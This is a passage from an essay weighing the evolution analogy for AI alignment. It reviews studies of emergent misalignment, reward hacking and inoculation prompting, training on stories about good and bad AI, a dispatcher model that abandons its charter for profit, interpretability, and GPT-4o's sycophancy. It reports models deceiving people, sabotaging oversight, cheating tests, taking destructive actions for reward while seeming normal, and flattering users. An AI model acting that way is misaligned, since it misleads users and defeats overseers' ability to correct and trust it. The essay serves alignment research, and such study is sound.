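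Another experiment bears directly on the argument from order. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, for wrong answers in four fields. Rewards carry far less information than written examples, yet the model still became broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues suggest that this kind of misalignment is easy to specify because the model may already have a representation of it. Some of the models' written reasoning contained references to playing a "bad boy" persona.

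Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such features back to text. In four open-weight models, they found features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm that rose after bad training, and turning up a single feature could make an aligned model misbehave in up to 62 percent of its answers. When they searched a million web documents for those most closely connected with these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, add some evidence that the outcome depends on the model's earlier state. A model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

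Further training can also reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues took the copy of GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 percent, even though the advice had nothing to do with programming.

These results are good evidence for part of Pope's case. A lesson about car maintenance gives no guidance on bank robbery, and the model generalised from one to the other through a recognisably human kind of badness. There were no ready-made characters for natural selection to act on. But 6,000 bad examples were enough to replace the helpful character and 120 good ones brought it back, so the character looks more like a role than a settled motive. The graders were also looking for familiar kinds of malice, so they would have passed a model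 that had picked up a strange new preference about, say, the length of conversations.

### Cheating with permission

Developers don't usually train models on wrong answers deliberately, but they sometimes reward cheating by accident, because a model can pass an automatic test by tampering with it. Earning a high score in a way the task's designers didn't want is called reward hacking. The worry is that a model that learns to cheat in this way will also become dishonest more generally.

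Wang and colleagues found a partial effect of this kind. Models they trained to cheat on real programming problems gave no misaligned answers on the main test questions, but deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in the company's production training and also found that misconduct could spread beyond the programming tasks. As a remedy, they told the model during training that cheating on these tasks was allowed. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this substantially reduced the wider misalignment, and Anthropic has since used the method in production.

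The method is called inoculation prompting. It makes sense if a model learns what an action implies about whoever does it. Parents who teach a child to bluff at poker don't expect to raise a liar, because everybody knows that bluffing is part of the game. If training simply produced an appetite for high scores, it would presumably do so with or without the permission. So the method is further evidence that training can act through human concepts, in this case the concept of breaking a rule.

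Ordinary safety training afterwards worked less well. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) says the Anthropic study found that later fixes didn't carry over beyond chat-like situations. Dubiński and colleagues repeatedly found the same pattern. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent helpful conversation. On ordinary questions, fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers were misaligned, but when they told it to answer inside a snippet of Python code, the figure was 25 percent. In another experiment, they trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with fish recipes that contained poison. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

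Permission can also leave the bad character in place. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography (his favourite composer was Wagner, for instance), all 90 in an unusual format. When they later asked the model its name in that format, it said Hitler 31 percent of the time. They then repeated the training with an instruction to account for the odd answers, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When questioned without that instruction, seven of the ten resulting models gave Hitler's name in at most 1 percent of answers. They gave it nearly every time when the instruction was included, and often even when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

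In Anthropic's production training, unlike in these experiments, the model learns from answers that it has written and reasoned through itself. Dubiński and colleagues imitated these two features separately, using deliberate lies about trivia. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own lies, the original instruction later produced misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent when it learned from another model's lies. Related instructions no longer produced any misaligned answers. Reasoning also reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it.

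A fishing trip has no bearing on whether one should be kind to a bored person. If it changes the model's answer, the model's good conduct depends partly on an irrelevant cue, and nobody can be sure which cues a new situation will contain. In terms of the earlier list, these models use the right concept to choose in familiar settings but don't dependably value it.

### Stories about good and bad AI

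If models take their characters from text, what people write about AI might affect how an AI behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and about 550 billion tokens of training text. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text with most mentions of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1 percent of invented documents, such as news articles, lectures and science fiction. One of these models got documents in which AIs behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and the other got documents in which they behaved well.

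Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two options. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. The invented documents covered some of these scenarios but not others. The models chose the bad option this often:

| What the model read | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
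|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with little about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Extra texts about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra texts about good AI | 9% | 6% |

The texts about good AI had a large effect, even in scenarios they didn't cover. The evidence that gloomy writing makes AI worse is weaker. The models that scored 45 and 51 percent chose the bad option about as often as chance, which is 50 percent, and the extra bad examples made no difference in scenarios they didn't cover. Removing text about AI helped, but far less than adding good examples.

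These models had only learned to predict text. As Tice and colleagues acknowledge, the questions measure how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave, although a language model's choices also start from such predictions. The team therefore gave all four models the same post-training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about good AI chose the bad option in 9 percent of the covered scenarios, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on text about bad AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier for later training to target.

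Adding the good examples only in the last tenth or so of training achieved most of the benefit, and average scores on tests of ability fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. But the method didn't protect models against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues also didn't test it with reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, which is now a large part of how companies train their best models.

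### The dispatcher who knows the rules

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of the difference between knowing what people value and being moved by it. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training in which the model reads documents that developers have chosen or written. Baines and colleagues invented a world of trading ships in which an AI dispatcher assigns each voyage to a crew. A charter tells dispatchers to share the work fairly, mainly by giving each voyage to the qualified crew that has had the fewest that year. The charter never mentions cost. Another kind of dispatcher hires the cheapest crew.

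They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then trained it on 8,192 example assignments in which the fairest choice was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted either motive. When tested on assignments where the fairest choice was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Another copy, trained on text about profit-seeking dispatchers and then on the same examples, chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time.

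This is an impressive result for the optimists. What the model had read determined its motive, which the examples had left open. Nothing similar happened in human evolution, where our ancestors could not have learned by reading what sweetness was for.

Baines and colleagues then changed 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 percent, so that the dispatcher chose a cheaper crew over the fair option. The share of charter-following choices fell from 90 to 13 percent. In conversation, however, the model's answers about the charter's clauses were as accurate as before, and it was about as likely to claim that it preferred following rules to making a profit.

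As with the thousand comparisons, only the few conflicting examples show which motive the trainers want, so in one sense the model learned correctly. But real post-training data contain mistakes and odd incentives, and developers hope that a model's principles will persist despite them. In this experiment, the principles taught with 190 million tokens did not persist after training on 164 bad examples.

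Other results support this. Before the change, the model kept to the charter however much more the fair crew cost. Afterwards, it followed the charter less often as the fair crew's price rose. When Baines and colleagues showed the model examples of only five of the charter's seven rules, it followed those five perfectly and the other two 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without the reading. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights, the reading raised that figure from 26 to 37 percent. When they replaced the example answers with reinforcement learning on another Gemma model, most of the benefit of the reading disappeared. With written reasoning switched on, that model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

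They ran most conditions only once, in a simple invented world, and they expect the large companies to have better methods. The companies' own results are mixed. According to Baines and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic found that documents about the principles in Claude's constitution improved its behaviour on unfamiliar tasks, and that the improvement could survive later reinforcement learning. Researchers at OpenAI found that such effects tended to disappear when they trained a model to reason. An Anthropic team also deliberately trained a model to seek reward. The model took destructive actions to get reward, but in ordinary conversation nobody could tell it from a normal model.

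So the dispatcher can represent the charter, describe it and say that it matters, and still not act on it. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a model's good answers about ethics don't prove that its motives are good. But it doesn't support their stronger expectation that the motives will be strange, because the dispatcher that abandoned the charter did so for profit, a very human motive.

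None of these experiments gave a model much more power than it had in training. They presented new questions, new scenarios and new combinations of crews, but the models were about as capable in testing as in training. Letting a model invent its own options would test its motives harder, since a model that kept to the charter at every listed price might not keep to it at prices nobody thought of.

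### Looking for motives inside the network

Testing every situation in advance would matter less if we could read a model's motives from its weights. There has been some progress towards this. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes work by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, on GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 percent of its 307,200 neurons, the small units that make up the network. In October 2026, with the help of AI tools, he estimated from a sample of 500 that about 70 percent have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture. He suggests that a neuron that responds to pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

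Nanda's objection is especially relevant to motives. The toxic persona was fairly easy to find because Wang and colleagues already knew what behaviour they were looking for and could compare the model before and after brief training. Finding that a concept is active also doesn't establish the motive behind it. The trickster often thinks about the widow's wellbeing, so she would need to know what he wants with it as well as that he is thinking about it.

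Anthropic's interpretability team no longer makes a complete picture its main aim, and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Part of the reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning, so people who read only its words will miss more. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly, so the team evidently doesn't regard its present tools as finished.

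## Humans who learned what is good for them and kept their sweet tooth

The culture reply to the missing-concept argument concerns what people are taught rather than genes and fitness. Children hear for years what is healthy and good, and they grow up able to explain it to others, but they still want ice cream.

Yudkowsky argues in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) that human taste buds respond to food as they did fifty thousand years ago, even though bread lacks nutrients that leaves and nuts used to supply. Soares adds, in a passage that Byrnes quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), that people who come to understand evolutionary fitness go on enjoying good food rather than eating for the sake of fitness, and will fight anyone who tries to take that enjoyment away.

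### From a child's lessons to a model's

The culture reply has six steps:

1. A child learns from other people's words, examples and corrections what is healthy and what is good.
2. This kind of learning resembles training on human data more than natural selection does.
3. So by adulthood people have the concept of health, and nobody can say of health, as Pope says of fitness, that the concept was missing.
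4. The taste for sweetness survives the teaching, and people go looking for sweetness without sugar.
5. So a concept that other people supply need not govern what a mind pursues.
6. AI models get their concepts of what people value in much the same way, so those concepts need not govern them either.

The second step is fairly strong. A parent who says "that's enough biscuits" is correcting a single act by a child who already knows the words, which natural selection could never do. A child of thirteen has heard about 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 150,000 times as much. If enough human talk could turn a concept into a motive, models would have a huge advantage over children, but according to the culture reply, volume is not the problem.

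The fifth step is only that taught concepts need not govern behavior, and one person who eats cake against their better judgment is enough to prove it. A developer would want to know how often taught concepts fail to govern behavior, and whether the cause of that failure also exists in a language model.

### Whose standard?

Four examples often come up in this argument, or could: a diabetic who chooses sucralose, a biologist who understands fitness and doesn't donate sperm, a celibate monk, and a vegetarian who eats imitation meat. Each person could fall short of the genes' standard, which is inclusive fitness, or of their own, which is what they would say they were trying to do. In the culture reply, an AI developer is like a parent or doctor who hopes the learner will adopt a standard and live by it. A developer should therefore worry about the cases where people fail a standard they learned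 and accepted.

Take the diabetic first. She learned from her doctor to keep her blood sugar down, and she puts sucralose in her tea. Suppose she scores drinks by adding up taste and harm:

score = *a* × taste − *b* × harm

Here *a* is how much she cares about taste and *b* is how much she cares about her health. Sugared tea has a taste of 1 and a harm of 1, tea with sucralose has 0.9 and 0.1, and plain tea has 0 and 0. She prefers sucralose to sugar if *b* is more than a ninth of *a*, and to plain tea if *b* is less than nine times *a*. Anyone between those limits will choose sucralose, including someone who cares eight times as much about health as about taste. Her choice shows that she still likes sweetness and that her concept of health has some influence, since otherwise she would have taken the sugar.

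All this assumes that sucralose does little harm. In 2023 the World Health Organization advised people not to use non-sugar sweeteners to control their weight, which might suggest that sucralose doesn't help the dieter. In the randomised trials behind the guideline, most of which lasted three months or less, people who used sweeteners ended up 0.71 kg lighter on average than people who didn't. But in the studies that followed people for years without telling them what to drink, heavier users had a 76 percent higher risk of obesity. People who are gaining weight often switch to diet drinks, which could explain much of the higher risk, and the WHO made its recommendation conditional partly for that reason. It also exempted people who already have diabetes.

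Chakravartti and colleagues looked at hunger more directly in a brain-imaging trial, *Non-caloric sweetener effects on brain appetite regulation* (2025). They had 75 young adults drink sucralose, equally sweet table sugar and plain water on separate occasions. Blood flow in the hypothalamus, a region that helps control appetite, was higher after sucralose than after either of the other drinks. People also felt hungrier after sucralose than after sugar, but no hungrier than after water. Sugar dulls hunger and sucralose doesn't, so people who replace sugar with sucralose lose that effect. But the trial followed each drink for only about two hours, so it doesn't show what regular users eat over a year.

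For people with diabetes, sucralose probably serves both taste and health, so it is a weak example for the culture reply. It breaks the old link between sweetness and calories, as in the analogy, but people with diabetes use it for that reason.

The example of the biologist has a different problem, which is that his lack of interest is common, to judge by an online poll described in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the poll, a "shady superbeing" offers, for one dollar, to have a million children born next year, each with one of your chromosomes. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 48.9 percent refused. At a price of 10,000 dollars, only 30 percent accepted. Yudkowsky and Soares equate the offer to 21,739 children, dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes a person has. But a child inherits only 23 chromosomes from each parent, so the true figure is about twice that, which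 makes the refusals even more striking. They warn against taking the poll too seriously, since the respondents were Yudkowsky's Twitter followers and some may have distrusted the superbeing.

The biologist falls short by the standard of genetic fitness, but nobody taught him that he ought to spread his genes. His professors only explained what fitness is. In *humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares refuses to trade his enjoyment of scenery for a better tool for spreading his genes, and this violates no standard he holds. The biologist's case shows that understanding a target doesn't make people want it, but it isn't evidence about targets they have learned to value.

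A monk who keeps his vow of celibacy follows a value he learned against a drive at least as strong as the taste for sugar. It is uncertain whether he fails by the standard of passing on genes, even though he seems the clearest case. *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits* (Micheletti and colleagues, 2022) covers 530 households in Tibetan villages in western China, where families used to send a son to the monastery. Men with a monk for a brother had more children than other men, probably because the monk wasn't competing for the family's land and yaks. By Hamilton's rule, the extra nephews and nieces could make up for some or all of the children the monk didn't have.

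Many people who take such vows break them. Richard Sipe, a psychotherapist and former monk, estimated from decades of interviews that about half of Catholic priests in the United States were practising celibacy at any one time. His interviewees weren't a random sample, so the figure may be far from accurate.

A vegetarian who eats a soya burger still has a taste for meat but satisfies it in a way that fits a learned value. For some vegetarians, the value also changes the taste. *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian* (Rozin, Markwith and Stoess, 1997) reported that people who gave up meat for moral reasons found it more disgusting than people who gave it up for their health. But in a 2014 survey of more than 11,000 Americans by Faunalytics, an animal-advocacy research group, 84 percent of those who had ever been vegetarian or vegan had gone back to eating meat.

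| Person | Fails the genes' standard? | Fails their own? |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic who takes sucralose | Probably not | No |
| Biologist who doesn't donate sperm | Yes | No |
| Monk who keeps his vow | Usually, though perhaps less than it seems | No |
| Vegetarian who eats imitation meat | Probably not | No |

All four people meet the standards they accept. The culture reply needs examples of people who lapse, such as a former vegetarian who eats a bacon sandwich or a dieter who gets up at midnight for ice cream.

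### How far knowledge changes what people do

People often fail to do what they intend to do, and psychologists have measured the gap. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, pooled 47 experiments that succeeded in changing people's intentions, on subjects from exercise to condom use. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much. The average person in the treated group scored higher than about 75 percent of the untreated group on intention, but higher than only 64 percent on behaviour.

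Knowing about nutrition is only modestly linked to eating well. *Relationship between nutrition knowledge and dietary intake* (Spronk et al., 2014) reviewed 29 studies. In 19 of them, people who knew more about nutrition ate somewhat better, usually more fruit and vegetables, but all the correlations were below 0.5. Even a correlation of 0.5 would mean that knowledge accounted for only a quarter of the variation in diet, and these studies can't show that the knowledge caused the better diet.

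A drug trial suggests that advice on healthy living works better when appetite changes too. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults with Overweight or Obesity*, Wilding and colleagues (2021) gave nearly 2,000 people regular counselling on diet and exercise for 68 weeks, along with either a placebo or semaglutide, which reduces appetite. The placebo group lost an average of 2.4 percent of their weight, while the semaglutide group lost 14.9 percent.

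These figures support the fifth step of the culture reply, but they also partly support its critics. Taught concepts change behaviour by a moderate amount. They can occasionally override hunger altogether, as when ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death in 1981. People who inject semaglutide every week are using new technology to bring their evolved appetite into line with what they have learned about health. From the evolution analogy, we would expect people with more power over their surroundings to satisfy their tastes in new ways, as they did with sucralose, but some also use that power to weaken the taste.

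### What a tongue has and a language model doesn't

The main rejoinder to the culture reply is that these lapses have a specific cause that pretraining doesn't reproduce. People are born with a circuit that makes sugar rewarding. Teaching adds a concept of health but leaves the circuit in place, so the two compete when people choose what to eat. A language model learns about both sugar and health from text, and has no inborn circuit that makes sugar rewarding.

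The circuit is there from birth. In the 1970s Jacob Steiner put drops of sweet and bitter liquid on the tongues of newborn babies who had not yet been fed. They relaxed and sucked at the sweet drops and grimaced at the bitter ones, and so did babies born without most of their brain's outer layer. The liking for sweetness also resists change. Wise and colleagues (2016), in *Reduced dietary intake of simple sugars alters perceived sweet taste intensity but not perceived pleasantness*, put some volunteers on a low-sugar diet for three months. By the end, those volunteers rated the same puddings as about 40 percent sweeter than the other volunteers did, but liked them just as much. A later, larger experiment, the Sweet Tooth Trial, had 180 adults eat more or fewer sweet foods for six months and found no change in how much they liked sweetness.

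Culture has reversed some innate tastes, though it has done very little to change the taste for sweetness. Chilli causes pain, and babies hate it, but Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller found that children in a Mexican village came to like it at around five to seven years old, after years of watching their families enjoy it. The village's pigs and dogs ate chilli in scraps every day but almost never came to like it.

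In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes argues that culture reaches human motives through an inborn drive he calls Approval Reward. People feel good when someone they admire is pleased with them, and also when they only imagine that person's approval. On this view, that is why people take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching. Someone saving for a car also feels proud straight away, so they aren't just suffering now for a reward in three months.

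Byrnes thinks that wanting candy and wanting not to want it both come from innate rewards, the first from taste and the second mostly from approval. He disagrees with the common view that the candy is an urge and the diet is reason. If he is right, when a dieter gives in at midnight, one drive has lost to a stronger one, and knowledge affected only what the weaker drive aimed at.

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that developers can't just "raise the AI like a child", because culture shaped human values by way of our exact brain make-up. They suggest, for example, that we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe because our ancestors modelled other people using the same brain they used to feel their own pain. An AI starts without that shortcut. This is a good reason to doubt that human text will make a model kind in the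 way that an upbringing makes a child kind. But if culture's effects depended on the human brain, so did its failure to cure people of liking sugar, and the sweet tooth is then poor evidence about a learner with a different make-up. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about the brain and their argument from the sweet tooth therefore weaken each other.

On *Clearer Thinking*, Soares also cited the Soviet attempt to raise a thoroughly altruistic "new Soviet man", and concluded that people aren't blank slates. That is surely true, but the Soviet Union isn't a clean test of it, because the state that taught altruism at school also rewarded factory managers for meeting quotas on paper and citizens for having well-placed friends. People may have failed to become altruists because of their nature, or because other behavior brought rewards in everyday life.

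### Copying without wanting to

Language models differ from people in how they imitate as well as in what rewards them. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes points out that people copy others when they want to. You are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone you admire does, and less likely if someone you despise does. A pretrained model doesn't need to want to copy, because learning to predict something also makes it more likely to write it. Byrnes calls this the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior", and he thinks nothing like it happens in a brain.

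Byrnes illustrates the alternative with a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. An observer without social instincts learns what Ahmed wants and what happens to people who queue, but this doesn't make the observer want to queue unless the observer already likes ice cream. Byrnes expects future AIs that learn mainly from reward to see people this way, as facts to take into account. He thinks today's language models are safer because they got so much of their behaviour from imitating people, and picked up human-like desires along with it.

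That last point complicates the rejoinder, because a model that can't taste sugar has still read millions of sentences by people who love it. Pretraining teaches it the dietary advice and also how people talk themselves out of following it. A model that imitates people can therefore imitate both the standards and the lapses, even though no circuit makes either one rewarding.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes a more sweeping version of the rejoinder. Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, thinks all values began with living things' need to feed and repair themselves to stay alive. An animal that relied on natural selection alone to correct its mistakes would die of them, so evolution gave animals internal stand-ins for selection, such as a bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it can kill. Language models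 don't maintain themselves, and nothing in them corresponds to hunger. Heylighen concludes that they have no goals of their own and that they absorb human values from text along with human knowledge. He thinks the remaining task is to get models to apply those values intelligently.

Heylighen is right that pretraining contains no struggle to survive, but a system can acquire values, which he defines as systematic preferences, without one. The AI dispatcher in Baines and colleagues' experiment came to prefer cheap crews after 164 examples. Heylighen also describes how AI systems in reinforcement learning exploit loopholes in their scoring, so he accepts that a reward can lead a machine away from what its makers intended. Metabolism explains where animals got their rewards, but developers can write a reward for a machine that has no metabolism.

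### How much culture passes on

The culture reply also depends on culture passing on enough to count as training. Pope has argued that for nearly all of evolutionary history it did not. What each animal learned died with it, and only a slight genetic change reached the next generation. Human abilities rose sharply once people found a way to pass on much of what they had learned. Pope thinks AI developers already have a way to do this, because models learn from human writing, so he expects no similar leap in AI.

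Jan Kulveit, who leads an AI alignment research group in Prague, considers this account of history somewhere between speculative and wrong. Passing on what one has learned is so useful that evolution produced many ways to do it, from parental teaching and imitation to hormones in the womb and the dams that beavers leave behind. Kulveit notes that about a tenth of the neurons in certain areas of a monkey's brain respond both when the monkey does something and when it watches another do it. He takes this as a sign that animals had plenty of capacity for imitation long before human civilisation.

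He suggests that the content people passed on changed. He imagines a fantasy world where an ancestor who repeats exactly the right 128 bits can cast a spell that raises fitness by half. Everyone there can transmit 128 bits, but nobody has the right ones until somebody stumbles on them, and then everything changes quickly. On this view, human culture became a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread from brain to brain and the ones that spread best survived.

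One reader objected that Kulveit's channels are very weak compared with speech. A beaver's dam changes the landscape, but the young learn nothing from it about building dams, and a learner can copy a movement without learning why anyone makes it. The objection seems right about beavers, but it does less to weaken Kulveit's main point that nobody understands the take-off of human culture well enough to draw firm lessons from it for AI.

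If culture is an evolutionary process, its training target is how well ideas spread, not the good of the people who learn them. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people, with a large part in ending slavery, and suggest that it spread partly because it led Christians to send out missionaries. Ideas about food spread the same way. Children learn about vegetables from the same culture that gives them birthday cake, Easter chocolate and soft drink advertisements.

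The taste for sweetness has survived a great deal of teaching, but much of that teaching favoured sweets. A fair test would need a culture that consistently condemned sweets. Religious food laws come closer. Many Muslims and Jews who grow up without pork find the idea of eating it repulsive, although their taste buds are no different from those of people who love bacon. What a culture teaches consistently and from an early age can become a motive. Pork is easier to give up than sweetness, though, since people can enjoy other meat.

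Developers choose a model's training data, within limits, and could make that data more consistent than any child's upbringing. Tice and colleagues tried this in an experiment with texts about well-behaved AI.

### A designer on the savannah

Several objections to the evolution analogy depend on natural selection being blind and working only on genes. Byrnes doesn't find the analogy useful either, and has proposed a replacement that avoids these objections.

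He imagines an intelligent designer called Ev, working on the African savannah 100,000 years ago, who wants to make creatures with high inclusive genetic fitness. She gives them a brain that can learn during a lifetime, then thinks hard about what that brain should find rewarding and makes sensible choices. Injuries are bad, so she installs pain. Calories are good, so she puts a sweetness detector on the tongue and connects it to reward, with a second system that turns the reward down when the creature is full. She tests her humans on the savannah, fixes what goes wrong, and leaves them alone for 100,000 years.

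When she comes back, she finds things she would have struggled to predict:

- People care intensely about arbitrary matters, such as the position of Jupiter or the exact design of a tattoo.
- Some of them dislike the drives she gave them and have changed them. They take Ozempic (a brand of semaglutide) for their appetite and Adderall for their attention.
- They have invented ice cream and Coca-Cola, which set off her sweetness detector, and video games, which satisfy an urge to explore that she meant for the surrounding countryside.

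In this version, the AI developer corresponds to Ev, not natural selection. AI training corresponds to what a person learns in a lifetime, and the trained AI corresponds to an adult human. The 100,000 years correspond to a future in which AIs act on their own for a long time and invent new technology without human approval.

Ev has foresight, so MacAskill's point that evolution wasn't trying to produce anything doesn't undermine the story. The story is also consistent with Pope's account that people like ice cream because eating it triggers a reward. Ev chose that reward, and it was a good choice at the time, but she couldn't list everything that people would one day find to trigger it.

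The story is less worrying for language models than for the AIs Byrnes has in mind, for two reasons. Ev controls only her humans' reward, whereas the developer of a language model can also choose what it reads and show it thousands of examples of the desired behavior. Ev also leaves for 100,000 years, but a developer can test a model and retrain it the next day. A developer who gave AIs the power to act alone for years would lose much of this second advantage, and Byrnes expects that somebody will do this.

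He also thinks the first advantage would disappear in AIs built more like brains. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he calls the reward function "by far our most important intervention point" for such systems, and considers giving them something like sympathy and Approval Reward. He doesn't expect copying the human versions to be enough. Human drives have always operated in a human body that grew up at human speed among other people, and the same drives might have different effects in a machine.

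Byrnes imagines a pessimist and an optimist debating whether good conduct depends on some chance of getting caught. The pessimist says that a mind far cleverer than everyone around it could lie without that risk, and would have nothing to hold it back. The optimist answers that people can care about how they look in the eyes of Jesus, or even of a cartoon character, whom nobody can deceive or brainwash into approving. The monk alone in his cell is a good example for the optimist. The pessimist replies that people with unchecked power, or without any company, tend to behave badly.

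### What could play the part of taste

Pretraining gives language models no built-in sweetness detector, but some researchers think it leaves tendencies that are just as hard to get rid of as a dieter's sweet tooth. Tice and colleagues cite 2025 work by Ji and colleagues on "alignment elasticity", the finding that models resist further training and drift back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. The Kempner Institute's *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* similarly reports that the way models weigh being informative against being kind shifted most early in training, and that the choice of base model and pretraining data had more lasting effects than the choice of feedback data or training method.

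If that holds in general, the usual version of the analogy is backwards. Culture acts on tastes people already have, whereas developers' rewards act on something like culture, which a language model has already learned from human writing. What the model learned from that writing would then be the part that is hard to change.

Soares told *Clearer Thinking* that pretraining probably leaves models with a shallow impulse to produce text that resembles the real thing. A model asked for a legal brief may invent cases, since real briefs are full of cases and almost never contain the words "I don't know". Developers spent years telling models not to make things up, with limited success. Soares also mentions models that can say that a person in a psychotic state should get some sleep, yet encourage the delusion when they talk to such a person. These models resemble the dieter who can recite the advice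 but doesn't follow it. While the invented cases may come from imitation, the encouragement looks more like something models learned from users' approval.

Baines and colleagues' dispatcher is evidence against the view that what a model reads early always outweighs later training. But its texts about the charter were a small fraction of what a model reads in pretraining, so the experiment doesn't rule out that tendencies learned from the whole of pretraining are harder to change.

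Byrnes uses made-up numbers to illustrate how much each stage of training contributes. He imagines a difficult mathematical proof that a network with random weights would produce with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. The probability rises to 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after feedback from people or other AIs, and 30 percent after reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check. Pretraining therefore supplies 156 of the 164 doublings in probability, or 95 percent (Byrnes says 99 percent). He infers that later training mostly picks out patterns the model already has.

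Selecting among characters the pretrained model can already play is enough to cause trouble with motives. The last eight doublings multiply the probability by 300. The same factor could make a character that the pretrained model would play once in a thousand answers appear in nearly a third of them. Byrnes himself thinks that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks selects for success by any means, and that each gain in competence may reduce the decency that came from human text. He is unsure whether careful developers could prevent that loss entirely.

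The human sweet tooth is a warning about language models only if some later stage of training rewards them the way the tongue rewards people. Sugar is rewarding at every meal, however much the eater has learned about health, because the tongue responds to sweetness regardless of that knowledge. A rater's approval or a passed test could work the same way if it rewarded the same cue millions of times, including when the cue no longer matched the goal and the model had learned enough to detect the difference. If the reward followed the goal in those cases, or if there were too little of it to outweigh what the model had learned from text, the model would have nothing like a sweet tooth competing with its concept of what is good for people.

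## Whether models acquire their own substitutes for what they were trained on

Language models flatter people and cheat on tests, and both habits look a little like a sweet tooth. How similar they are depends on what the models' training rewarded. If people rewarded flattery, a model that flatters has learned what they taught it.

### What would count as a model's sucralose

A model would have its own sucralose only if it pursued something that accompanied the training target, and sacrificed the target for it once the two no longer coincided. The model would also have to be able to state what the target is, since otherwise a critic could attribute the behavior to a missing concept.

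Faulty labels can produce behaviour that looks like a substitute. If raters favour pleasing answers, as in the example of the thousand comparisons, flattery is part of the training target, and better labels should remove it. They wouldn't necessarily remove a real substitute, which was never part of the target, just as people like sucralose even though natural selection never rewarded anyone for eating it.

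*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentions two older systems that help separate the cases. One, a network, learned to detect pneumonia on X-rays partly by recognising which hospital had taken the picture, since some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The other, an AI in a boat-racing game, sped round in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race.

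| Learner | Did training reward the proxy where it parted from the goal? | Can the learner say what the goal is? |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray network | No | No |
| Racing boat | Yes | No |
| Person who takes sucralose | No | Yes |

A language model that fitted the last row would be a serious problem for anyone who thinks that learning human concepts breaks the analogy.

### Flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it did so because the new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting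 sycophancy.

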